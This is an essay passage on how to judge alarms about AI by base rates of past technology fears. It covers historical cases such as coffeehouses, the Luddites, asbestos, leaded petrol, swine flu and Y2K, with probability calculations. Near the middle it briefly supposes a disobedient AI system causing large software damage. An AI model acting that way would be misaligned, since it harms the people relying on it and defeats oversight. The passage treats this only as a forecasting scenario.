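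Novelty seems to matter too. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology believe less strongly that it corrupts the young. It also notes that complaints about the printing press largely stopped once printing was no longer new.

The strongest version of the argument is that people raise the alarm over nearly every new medium, whatever its effects, and that the alarm usually proves false. If so, alarm over AI is weak evidence of danger, and a forecaster should start by assigning it a low probability.

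The weak point is the claim that the alarm usually proves false. Orben says that most panics ended because people started worrying about something else, and she does not say that evidence refuted the old fears. She also thinks it is only a matter of time before someone invents a harmful technology. A fear can also fade because people have got used to the harm. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* mentions early portable cameras, which people saw as a threat to privacy until society adapted to them. Strangers can still photograph anyone in the street, so the critics may have correctly predicted the loss of privacy and misjudged only how long people would mind it.

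The cycle also doesn't help people judge a fear while it is still rising, because fear of a truly dangerous technology would start low and rise too. The two cases would differ only later, when the harm came or failed to come. In 2023 Grady and Castro placed generative AI at the "rising panic" stage and advised governments to postpone laws aimed at it until the cycle had ended. Following that advice would do little harm if the fear is false, but if it is true, governments would be waiting for the harm to happen. Grady and Castro acknowledge that some past concerns were legitimate and that society often adapted to reduce the risks.

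### The coffee argument

A popular short version of the argument is that AI will prove as safe as coffee did. In *The doomers were right* (2025), the blogger algon33 notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears of coffee.

Scott Alexander replied to the coffee argument on Astral Codex Ten in 2024. He compared it to saying that someone once wrongly thought halibut were not fish, so AI is a fish. He then considered more sensible readings. One is that most technologies turn out well, but people make the same argument using overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. Another is that the example only shows that alarms can be false. That would refute someone who was absolutely certain of disaster, but hardly anyone is. One false alarm doesn't give us reason to expect another alarm to be false, just as one lottery winner doesn't give other people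 reason to expect to win.

Alexander's most useful point is that an example's weight as evidence depends on how someone found it. Suppose a man says that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. That fact is weak evidence if he came across it by chance, but almost no evidence if he went looking for facts in Russia's favour, because even the weaker side in a war is better at something.

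The same is true of coffee, as the likelihood ratio shows. Suppose a forecaster cannot decide whether 20% or 50% of technology fears come true. A fear drawn at random from all past fears has an 80% chance of being a false alarm if the 20% figure is right, and a 50% chance if the 50% figure is right. Drawing a false alarm therefore favours the 20% figure by a ratio of 1.6. Someone who searched for a false alarm was almost certain to find one in either case, so the ratio for that find is about 1.

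Alexander admits that he once accepted an argument of the same form. When he first read Stuart Russell's story about Rutherford and nuclear chain reactions, he thought it a helpful warning against being sure that superintelligent AI was impossible. He realized only later that this argument also relied on one case to support a general conclusion, a flaw he had noticed at once when his opponents argued that way. Before using an example, a forecaster can guard against this by imagining that an opponent has used one just like it to support the opposite conclusion.

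### Rules for the list

A fair list needs a rule for inclusion, written down before anyone looks at how the cases turned out. For example, the rule might include every machine or medium that reached a tenth of American homes between 1900 and 2000, and every prediction of harm from it that three named newspapers printed in its first ten years. Such a rule will bring in many dull cases, which is a good sign that the list is fair.

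Another method is to use a list that someone else compiled. To find out which ways of predicting the future work, the programmer Dan Luu scored the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to check. All of them had poor records. Because he used an existing list, he could not have picked the people to get that result, although a list of famous futurists may over-represent people who make bold predictions.

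For each case, the list should record the exact claim, its date, who made it, how severe the predicted harm was and when it was supposed to happen by. It should also record whether the person had helped to build the technology or stood to lose money from it. What people did about the warning belongs in the entry too, because a warning that led people to prevent the harm was not a false alarm. The list should include confident assurances that a technology was safe, scored by the same rules. Two people should score every entry separately and then compare their results.

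One fear often contains several claims, so each claim needs its own score. When sound films arrived in 1927, musicians feared for their jobs. Grady and Castro count this fear as unfounded because recordings did not replace live shows. But many of the musicians whom cinemas had paid to accompany silent films lost their work because cinemas no longer needed them.

Severity matters for the same reason. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) quotes the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who predicted between the wars that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, and bombers destroyed cities, but civilisation survived. Baldwin foresaw the bombing but overestimated how much it would destroy.

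### Four cases

The table scores eight claims about four technologies.

| Claim | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coffeehouses will breed revolt | Kings | Partly right |
| Trains will kill people | Opponents of railways | Right |
| The motion of trains will drive passengers mad | Some Victorian doctors | Wrong |
| Machines will ruin skilled textile workers | The Luddites | Right |
| Machines will permanently reduce employment | Some economists of the time | Wrong |
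| Television will fill children's time | Parents and critics | Wrong at first, later largely right |
| Television will make children violent | A US government task force | Not established |
| Television will ruin people's ability to read difficult books | Critics of television | Disputed |

Charles II of England tried to close the coffeehouses in 1675 because people criticised his government in them, but he gave up within two weeks. Alexander says that people who met in coffeehouses helped to organise the revolution of 1688, which overthrew Charles's brother, and later the French Revolution. This is only partly right because both revolutions had many other causes. Kings considered such revolutions harmful, but many of their subjects saw them as a benefit. The list should therefore record separately whether the predicted event happened and whether it was bad.

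In 1830, a locomotive ran over and killed the well-known politician William Huskisson at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first intercity line. A quite different fear was that trains caused madness. Doctors suggested in medical journals that the shaking and speed of trains injured the brain, and newspapers warned of violent lunatics in the carriages. Neither claim was about the end of the world, although the investor Sarah Guo has said that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would cause it.

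The Luddites were right to fear for their own trade. According to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, many were skilled men who had served seven-year apprenticeships, and each new machine could do the work of several of them. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made breaking machines punishable by death. For roughly three decades before the 1840s, which historians call Engels' Pause, productivity and profits rose while wages and living standards did not. Many of the Luddites would have died before industry made almost everyone richer.

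The Luddites' troubles had other causes besides machines. The Napoleonic Wars had brought food shortages and higher taxes, and unemployment had risen sharply in the textile districts, according to National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*. Economists of the Industrial Revolution also disagreed about whether technology would reduce employment, as the economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth report in an LSE blog post about their study of past predictions.

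When Friedberg calls the worry about AI and jobs a Luddite idea, the comparison only partly supports his point. It suggests that AI will not leave most people permanently without work, but also that some skilled workers could lose their living for the rest of their careers.

The score for fears about television depends heavily on when they are judged. Orben cites a large 1961 study that found television did not dominate children's lives or make them more aggressive. By the 1980s, American children were watching it for 14 hours and 40 minutes a week, more than they had spent on all media in 1934. A task force called violence on television a major contributory factor in American violence, although good evidence for this was lacking.

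The main support here for the claim about reading is algon33's *The doomers were right*, which argues that people who warned about new technologies were usually correct. algon33 treats it as obvious that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. Proving that would take reading tests from before and after television arrived, and some way to separate television's effect from that of changes in schooling. The essay is a useful correction, but if it counts a warning as right whenever something similar happened later, it makes the opposite mistake to people who dismiss such warnings.

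Railways can count as a panic or as a danger that people foresaw, depending on which claim someone picks. These four technologies are famous examples, so the share of claims about them that came true can't show how often technology fears come true in general.

### What archives leave out

The best-known collection of old technology fears is Pessimists Archive, a website of newspaper cuttings. The site displays endorsements from the psychologist Steven Pinker, the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who praises it for documenting alarm over "many beneficial innovations". Axios' *We've always been afraid of technology* (2017) describes it as a collection of some of the best reactions to new inventions. Both descriptions suggest that the site is more likely to include a fear if it now looks silly.

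Lists of past technology fears tend to leave out the ones that came true. According to Scientific American, drivers distracted by mobile phones kill thousands of people a year. Yet hardly anyone remembers worry about phones in cars as a technology fear, because it is now seen as an ordinary road safety concern.

To illustrate how large the effect can be with invented numbers, suppose 20 of 100 fears came true. An archive of panics includes 64 of the 80 false ones and only 2 of the 20 true ones. A worried writer's collection of ignored warnings includes 18 of the true ones and 8 of the false ones.

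| | Came true | Did not | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fears | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Archive of panics | 2 | 64 | 3% |
| Archive of ignored warnings | 18 | 8 | 69% |

Every entry in both archives could be accurate. The distortion comes from the chance that each kind of fear has of getting in:

$$\frac{\text{true in archive}}{\text{false in archive}} = \frac{\text{all true}}{\text{all false}} \times \frac{\text{share of true ones kept}}{\text{share of false ones kept}} = \frac{20}{80} \times \frac{0.10}{0.80} = \frac{1}{32}$$

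If we knew that the archive of panics was eight times as likely to keep a false fear as a true one, we could multiply the archive's odds of a fear being true by eight to get the real odds of 1 to 4. In practice, nobody knows that figure. Collecting more cases in the same way doesn't help, because true fears would still make up 3% of an archive ten times as large.

### No hits in 20 cases

Even if a fair list contains 20 feared technologies and none of them caused the harm in question, the next one still could. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* comes close to ruling this out when it reports that the base rate for human extinction is zero and concludes that estimates of the threat from technology ought to start from zero. No evidence could change the estimate of a forecaster who started there, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

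The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a better answer in the 18th century. If an event has happened $s$ times in $n$ cases, his rule of succession gives the probability that it will happen in the next case as

$$P(\text{next}) = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

For no hits in 20 cases, this is 1/22, or about 4.5%. To see where the figure comes from, let $p$ be the unknown chance of harm in each case. The probability of 20 cases without harm is $(1-p)^{20}$. If every value of $p$ was equally plausible at the start, the chance of harm in the next case is the average of $p$, weighted by how well each value explains the record:

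$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^{20}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{20}\,dp} = \frac{1/(21 \times 22)}{1/21} = \frac{1}{22}$$

The rule assumes that every case, including the next one, has the same chance of harm, and that once this chance is known, the result of one case doesn't help predict another. It also assumes that the list is fair and that a 99% chance of harm seemed as plausible beforehand as a 1% chance, so with no cases the rule gives a chance of 1/2.

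That last assumption is hard to accept for extreme harms, since nobody should have started by giving the bicycle a 50% chance of ending civilisation. If a forecaster had started with a figure of 1 in 100, and held it as firmly as if she had already seen 100 cases, the same 20 results would lower her estimate to 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. The 4.5% is therefore partly a result of Laplace's starting assumption, which still matters a great deal when there are only 20 cases.

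The result also depends on what counts as a case. If newspapers made ten separate claims about each of the 20 technologies and all 200 were false, the rule would give 1/202, or about 0.5%. But ten claims about the radio are not ten independent tests, because a technology that is harmless in one way is more likely to be harmless in others.

### Choosing the reference class

AI belongs to many classes at once, including new technologies, subjects of doom predictions, and dangers that their own makers warn about. Each class has its own record of past fears. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

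In Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor makes a strong recent argument based on predictions of doom. He describes successive fears that civilisation would end through ever deadlier wars, nuclear explosions, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. None of these has ended it. He thinks the public has a large appetite for such stories, and that experts slide from saying a disaster is possible to saying it is near. Still, he accepts that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

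Landau-Taylor also found that popular fears of this kind began only after the First World War. Trains, electric light and mass production changed daily life without causing such fears. The closest earlier example was a worry that coal would run out, which hardly spread beyond intellectuals. If he is right, Kitson's claim that every new technology has brought an existential panic is wrong. There have then been only a few popular predictions of doom, all within about the last century, and several of them concern the same technology, nuclear weapons, which still exist.

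Warnings from a technology's own makers form an even smaller class. Some of the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb warned against using it, and it killed more than 100,000 people in 1945. In the 1970s biologists paused some of their own gene-splicing experiments, and no disaster followed. Eric Drexler, who promoted the idea of molecular machines, warned that they might copy themselves out of control, but nobody has built them. Programmers warned that software would fail in the year 2000, and then spent years repairing it. Transformer points out that companies building AI are now also warning about it.

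| Class | Harm counted | Cases | Hits | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented list of feared technologies | End of civilisation | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| Landau-Taylor's predictions of doom | End of civilisation | 8 | 0 | 10% |
| The four warnings from makers | At least 100,000 deaths | 4 | 1 | 33% |

None of these figures is a good estimate for AI. The predictions of doom get a higher figure than the feared technologies only because there are fewer of them. The makers' warnings score highest partly because a lesser harm counts as a hit. If only the end of civilisation counted, they would have no hits and a figure of 17%, which comes almost entirely from Laplace's starting assumption. The four cases are also the ones that come easily to mind, so they break the rule about choosing cases before knowing the results.

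A forecaster should choose classes by features that could plausibly affect the harm, such as whether the technology can act without a person directing it. She should write down her choice before she looks at the record, then calculate the base rate for several classes and report the whole range. If the rates are close together, she can rely on them, but if they run from 1% to 30%, she will need to rely more on evidence about AI itself.

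For some worries she can count years instead of technologies. Take the $100 billion example, which runs until the end of 2030. Suppose that in 40 years of networked computing no software failure of any kind has done that much damage. Under Laplace's assumptions, the chance of at least one in the next $m$ years, after $n$ years without any, is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1} = \frac{4}{45} \approx 9\%$$

Counting 480 months instead of 40 years gives almost the same answer, so this method avoids the problem of deciding what counts as a case. But the 9% covers every kind of software failure, and a disobedient AI system would cause only some of them, so the figure is too high for the example. It could also be too low, because software now controls more valuable things than it did in 1990 and the chance per year may be rising.

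### Disasters that nobody could record

A list of past disasters could never include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. A person can learn about death from what happened to other people, but humanity has no records of non-human civilisations from which to learn about extinction in the same way.

Suppose a forecaster is comparing two theories about 20 past technologies. Under the first theory, none of them could have caused extinction. Under the second, each had a 10% chance of doing so, which gave humanity only a 12% chance of surviving them all ($0.9^{20}$). Humanity's survival would normally favour the first theory by a ratio of about 8. But the forecaster can only make the comparison if humanity survived, whichever theory is true. On that reasoning, the ratio is 1 and the record of survival gives no evidence for either theory over the other.

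Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is right. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, all of whom miss. She would not be alive to notice if they had hit her, but she could still reasonably suspect that they missed on purpose. If her survival is evidence about the marksmen, humanity's survival should be evidence about technology. The ratio would then be closer to 8.

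The problem affects only harms that leave no witnesses, not the record for job losses, false information or $100 billion of damage. Even for extinction, the record of smaller disasters is some help. If new technologies had often come close to killing everyone, some of them should have killed a tenth of humanity, and the survivors would have written about it. No technology has killed that many. This is fair evidence against dangers that come in many sizes, but weak evidence against one that would either do little harm or kill everyone.

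A simpler and probably more important weakness is that coffee, novels and bicycles had no plausible way to cause extinction, so the fact that they didn't is almost no evidence about technologies that might. A forecaster who leaves them out has very few cases left.

### Does using comparison classes help?

The best evidence on whether forecasters should use comparison classes comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports four years of experiments in which some forecasters received training and others did not. The training took less than an hour and used a checklist that began with finding comparison classes and their base rates, then covered common biases and the use of statistical models.

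The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no event, a simple version of it is

$$(f - o)^2$$

where $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70% to something that happens scores 0.09, and one who gives it 40% scores 0.36. Trained forecasters had scores 6% to 11% better than those of the control group. An average of 0.20, for instance, would have fallen to between about 0.18 and 0.19, which is a worthwhile gain for an hour's work.

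However, we can't credit comparison classes with all of the improvement. Chang and colleagues left it to later work to find out which parts of the training helped most. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes another group in the project that learned to think through scenarios, including their assumptions, causes, and best and worst cases. This group improved by about 10%, roughly as much as the people who learned about base rates. The tournament forecasters also had two advantages that people forecasting AI in 2030 lack. They were asked about political and economic events that they could compare with many similar ones, and they quickly found out how well they had done because the organisers could soon check the outcomes.

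### The dataset nobody has built

A fair list of technology fears would be useful to both sides, but there does not seem to be one. *marcel2's quick takes*, a short post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, proposed a spreadsheet of past claims that a new technology would lead to catastrophe. It would record whether several of the people building the technology thought it dangerous, and whether the claim could have stood up to scrutiny at the time. The post suggested paying researchers up to $20,000 to produce it within about two months. marcel2 had asked several people who work on AI safety whether they knew of such a dataset and had not found one, and nobody who replied to the post pointed to one.

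The closest thing to a fair list of past technology fears is a page by the research group AI Impacts that lists "warning signs" from the history of other technologies. Activists used these events to show that a technology was dangerous, and the events shaped policy for decades. Such a list helps explain how governments come to act, but it cannot provide a base rate because it leaves out fears that led to no such event.

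marcel2 expects a proper dataset to show that worries about AI are better founded than most past fears, while Grady and Castro would presumably expect the opposite. They could test this by agreeing on the rule for inclusion and the scoring before anyone looked up a case. Even 100 cases would help. If 20 of them came true, the real rate would probably lie between about 12% and 28%, a far narrower range than the 3% and 69% that the two invented archives gave for the same history.

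## Counting false alarms and missed warnings about health and environment

Popular fears about technology are hard to check because people seldom state them precisely. Warnings about chemicals and diseases are better documented, because inspectors and doctors put them in dated reports and later researchers often measured whether the harm occurred. The largest collections of such cases are two volumes from the European Environment Agency, an EU body.

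The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers 14 hazards, including radiation, asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. For each hazard, specialists traced the earliest warning, how people responded and the harm caused by the delay. The editors mostly picked hazards that had turned out to be real, so the volume, like any collection of ignored warnings, cannot show how often warnings are right.

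The editors looked for false alarms and asked industry for examples, but found none they thought strong enough to include. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) tried to fill that gap with a chapter on false alarms.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

For their chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67–95%) that the risk did not exist. They judged the science using reviews by international bodies where they could, then national reviews, then journal articles.

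| Category | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | The hazard exists and people or wildlife encounter it | 28 | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Unregulated alarm | No government acted on the warning | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics looked at one risk and ignored others | 7 | Nuclear power |
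| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | The government acted and the risk did not exist | 4 | Saccharin |

From 1977, the United States required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener, because it gave rats bladder cancer. Scientists now generally agree that it does not cause bladder cancer in humans. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease, to destroy much of the harvest again. The disease came back but did far less damage. American regulators were also slow to allow food irradiation, which kills bacteria, although reviews later found irradiated food safe to eat. The fourth case was a vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976.

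Hansen and Tickner's count can't support their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. They began with cases that critics of regulation had already complained about, and they did not search for missed warnings in the same way.

### Disputes about the count

Whether the MMR scare counts as a false alarm depends on the definition. Large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the scare doesn't count if regulators must have acted on the warning. That definition suits a study of regulators, but a forecaster who wants to know how often warnings are wrong should count the scare, because the vaccine would not have caused autism whatever governments did.

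The standard of proof also makes false alarms hard to find. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. A harmless chemical could therefore stay in the undecided group for decades.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, makes the opposite objection, that an earlier version of the study was too quick to call risks real. For example, Cox says it treated deliberately cautious official assumptions as measurements and statistical associations as causes. Cox argues that such criteria can make even a nonexistent risk count as real, which may be why the researchers found so few false alarms.

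The share of false alarms therefore depends heavily on how the cases on the list are classified. The four accepted false alarms are 5% of the 88 cases. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, the share would be 17%, and if the 32 undecided risks turned out not to exist either, it would be 53%. Reclassifying some of the "real" risks as false alarms, as Cox would, could raise it further.

Critics have also accused the project of favouring precaution. The Scientific Alliance, in a comment published by Cambridge Network, calls the 2013 volume highly political and says "high confidence" is a subjective judgment. It also wrongly says that the chapter left the MMR question undecided. Hansen was on the volume's editorial team. David Gee, who started the project, had been a director of Friends of the Earth, and two authors in the first volume worked for Greenpeace's laboratories.

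These are good reasons to check the scoring, which Hansen and Tickner made possible by publishing the whole list. They accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently. They can also fairly reply that an undecided case is not a false alarm, since some diseases take decades to appear. Their critics had leanings too. The list cites a single catalogue of "unfounded health scares" for 28 of the 88 cases. The supposed scares on the list include the destruction of the ozone layer and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer. Even if Cox were right about half of the 28 cases scored as real risks, critics of regulation would have dismissed 14 real dangers.

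### A less selective list

A book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, reviewed in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, is a better source for a base rate. Mazur examined 31 public controversies about the dangers of technology from 1948 to 1971. An earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had chosen them because they were controversial, whether or not the warnings were right. With a generation of hindsight, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid.

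That is 58%. If the 31 cases were a random sample, the actual share would probably lie between about 40% and 75%. But they were not random, because a warning had to become famous to be included. The scoring is open to dispute here too. For example, Hansen and Tickner's list cites Mazur's book for the claim that the alarm over the flavouring MSG was false, but puts MSG among the real risks. Still, the result is far from what we would expect if nearly all alarms were false, or if nearly all were true.

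### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease in 1899. The man said he was the only one still alive of the ten people in his workroom when he started, and that the others had died at around thirty. Murray repeated this to a government inquiry in 1906. That year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos mills.

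The patient's story was strong evidence if it was true. Suppose that one worker in five at an ordinary mill would have died over the same period. The probability that at least nine out of ten would die by chance is then

$$10 \times 0.2^9 \times 0.8 + 0.2^{10} \approx 0.000004$$

or about 1 in 240,000. The real figure would be higher, since tuberculosis could spread through a workroom, and the man might have been wrong about the deaths. But the factory's wage book and the local register of deaths would have cleared up much of the doubt, and nobody looked. Murray told the inquiry he had heard that factories now took considerable trouble to control the dust, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

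People kept giving that reassurance for most of the century. Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, so by the time anyone could show that the latest, cleaner conditions were dangerous, conditions had changed again. Visitors to the factories also met healthy old employees, but Deane had warned in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has some survivors, and that only a comparison of death rates would be convincing proof.

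Some outsiders recognized the danger of asbestos early. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. An insurer loses money by turning away safe customers, so these refusals were better evidence than the opinion of someone with no money at stake. In Britain, the first health study of asbestos workers, published in 1930, examined 363 of them. It found the lung disease asbestosis in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years, and in none of those with less than four. The study probably underestimated the disease, because it left out workers who had already left through illness.

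Britain introduced controls on asbestos dust in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. Makers of asbestos goods gained from the delay. Profits at Turner Brothers, a large British producer, peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, while workers, their families and the health service bore most of the cost of the disease. When the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that the company's long-serving workers had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, its directors tried to stop him from publishing, but he did so in 1955. Smoking made the link harder to prove. A later study found that asbestos multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking by ten, and the two together by more than fifty.

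Asbestos insulated boilers and slowed fires, but substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s. Britain did not ban all asbestos until the end of the 1990s. By 1965, experts already accepted that asbestos caused the cancer mesothelioma. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that a Dutch ban that year, instead of in 1993, would have spared 34,000 victims.

Deane's report did not prove all this, but it gave the government good reason to count deaths. Someone who asked for that count in 1906 would have been right to ask even if the count had shown no harm from asbestos.

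### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, but nobody knew whether small amounts in exhaust fumes would hurt people who breathed them for years.

*Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes the early warnings. In 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General asked General Motors about it. Thomas Midgley, its chief chemist, replied that the company had thought very seriously about the question but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

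General Motors then paid the government's Bureau of Mines to test the fumes on animals. The company that made the additive could comment on the reports and had to approve them before publication. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, refused to take part and asked for an unbiased investigation. He soon lost his contracts with the Bureau and with Standard Oil, one of the additive's backers.

In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant began hallucinating. Five died and 35 others had severe symptoms. Just after the fifth death, the Bureau reported that its animal tests showed no danger to the public. Medical critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the researchers had tested too few animals for too short a time.

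The industry reasonably argued that these workers had handled the concentrated additive, while drivers would be exposed only to traces of lead, but that was a reason to measure the traces. A government committee that examined the fuel in the mid-1920s did not ban it, but thought researchers should track its effects as use grew. Almost nobody outside the industry did this research for several decades. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, reports that the industry financed scientists willing to support it, and that lead was in 90% of American petrol from 1930 to 1976.

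People at the time could have asked for regular blood tests of garage workers, city children and farm children, run by researchers the industry did not pay. When independent scientists investigated in the 1960s and 1970s, they found that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. The industry had called these levels normal. Researchers now link even low lead levels in children with lasting harm to thinking and attention. In 1925, Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

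Gee helped write both the asbestos and lead chapters, and Needleman was a prominent critic of the lead industry, so a reader might expect them to judge manufacturers harshly. But they base their case largely on dated letters and official reports, which anyone can check.

### Swine flu

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. According to Hansen and Tickner, the experts expected an epidemic for several reasons. New strains usually appeared at a low level late in one flu season and spread widely in the next. Epidemics had struck in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so an eleven-year cycle suggested another in 1977. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

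These reasons were weaker than they looked. Three epidemics give only two intervals, which is very little evidence for a cycle. That year, British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four fell ill, with minor symptoms. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild.

President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Other officials thought distribution would then take too long, as it had in 1957. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when doctors noticed that a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, was more common among them. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases, six of them fatal, and the government suspended the programme.

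In this case, manufacturers could gain from the alarm by selling 200 million doses of vaccine, as some critics in Congress pointed out. But the officials had good reason to worry. The 1968 epidemic had cost the country $3.9 billion, so spending $135 million would have been worthwhile if it had more than about a 3.5% chance of preventing a loss that large. They could have acted on the warning and still learned more by storing the vaccine while they watched for cases outside the base.

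About 160 million Americans went without the vaccine, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. So the vaccine cannot have prevented an epidemic, and the warning was a false alarm.

### When success looks like a false alarm

The evidence is rarely so clear, because a precaution that works prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. The year 2000 computer bug is the best-known example. Many programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls fears of power cuts, failing water supplies and lost bank records. Governments and companies spent years on repairs, and very little went wrong when the date came.

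People still disagree about how much of the Y2K repair work was necessary. Crooked Timber's *The misallocation of scepticism* (2006) argues that for all but the most critical systems, it would have been far cheaper to wait for failures and fix them, and that consultants and computer companies gained from the alarm. A former consultant, whose statement appears in the forum thread *The millennium bug*, complains that people treat the success of the repairs as evidence that there was never a problem. *Y2K*, a post about AI safety, presents the repairs as an example to follow with AI.

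A quiet New Year in a country that had repaired its computers is almost no help in judging whether the danger was real. Suppose such a country had a 90% chance of avoiding trouble if the danger was real, and was certain to avoid it if the danger was imaginary. The quiet night then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which would lower a 50% belief in the danger only to 47%. If a country that had repaired nothing had a 10% chance of avoiding trouble when the danger was real, a quiet night there would have a ratio of 0.1 and would lower the same belief to 9%.

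Places that did not act are therefore the most informative. *Y2k “Seven Months After” Two “Double Binds” and A “Double Blindness”* (2017) reports that disruption was marginal almost everywhere, and that predictions of regional breakdowns with worldwide effects were mostly wrong. This counts against the worst fears, but less than the sum above suggests. Every country had made some repairs, and those that did little themselves could still use software that companies elsewhere had fixed. Some countries also relied less on computers.

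Engineers could test more directly by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired system. Thomas cites tests from 1997 in which typical embedded systems, the small computers inside other machines, failed about 5% of the time. So some of the faults were real, but the tests don't show how many would have done serious damage or how quickly people could have repaired them afterwards. The warning that unrepaired systems would fail was sound, but there is much less evidence that society would have broken down.

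Warnings about the ozone layer can't be tested by comparing countries, because all countries share one atmosphere. Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of CFCs. The worst predictions did not come true, and *Eco-sanity*, a 1994 book by Bast and colleagues, treated the danger as exaggerated.

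The evidence that CFCs were harmful comes from the order of events. British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, before the treaty to limit CFCs, so some of the harm had already occurred. The amount of CFCs in the air later fell, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. If CFCs had been harmless, cutting them should have made no difference. The evidence against leaded petrol is similar, because the lead in children's blood fell along with the lead in the air.

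The problem will come up again if 2030 ends without the $100 billion AI disaster. People who wanted strict controls will say that the controls worked, and others will say that they were unnecessary. Comparing careful companies with careless ones would help, provided that both had given their AI systems control of equally valuable things. It would also help if engineers removed a safeguard inside a sealed copy of a system and recorded what the system did. Both kinds of evidence will be much easier to collect if someone starts before the argument begins.

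### What marked the sound warnings

In the asbestos and lead cases, the first known victims were the people with the heaviest exposure. Asbestos workers were already ill when Deane wrote her report, and workers who handled the lead additive fell ill about two years after Clark's warning. Those who offered reassurance had little or no data. Murray was repeating what he had heard about dust control, and Midgley admitted that he had no measurements. Independent researchers later found that asbestos and lead were more dangerous than people had thought, whereas further research on swine flu and saccharin made the danger look smaller.

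None of these signs is reliable. The Fort Dix soldiers were ill too. By 1917, the British factory department had made two inquiries into asbestos and found too little evidence to justify further action, so someone who judged asbestos then by whether the evidence was growing would have been misled.

Mazur looked for such signs in his 31 cases. Warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or a campaign group. They were also more often valid when they did not appear amid a run of other health scares. The amount of news coverage made no difference, so a forecaster should not treat heavy publicity about AI as a sign either way. But Mazur's first sign would have counted against Deane, because she was a government agent.

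Four cases are also far too few to test a sign that someone noticed after learning how the cases ended. If a coin toss decided whether each case had some feature, the feature would perfectly separate the two sound warnings from the two false alarms one time in eight. Someone who tried ten such features would have about a 74% chance of finding at least one that seemed to work. A forecaster can use the signs to decide what to investigate first, but the signs should hardly change her estimate until someone has tested them on warnings that weren't used to choose them.

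## Scoring earlier predictions about AI

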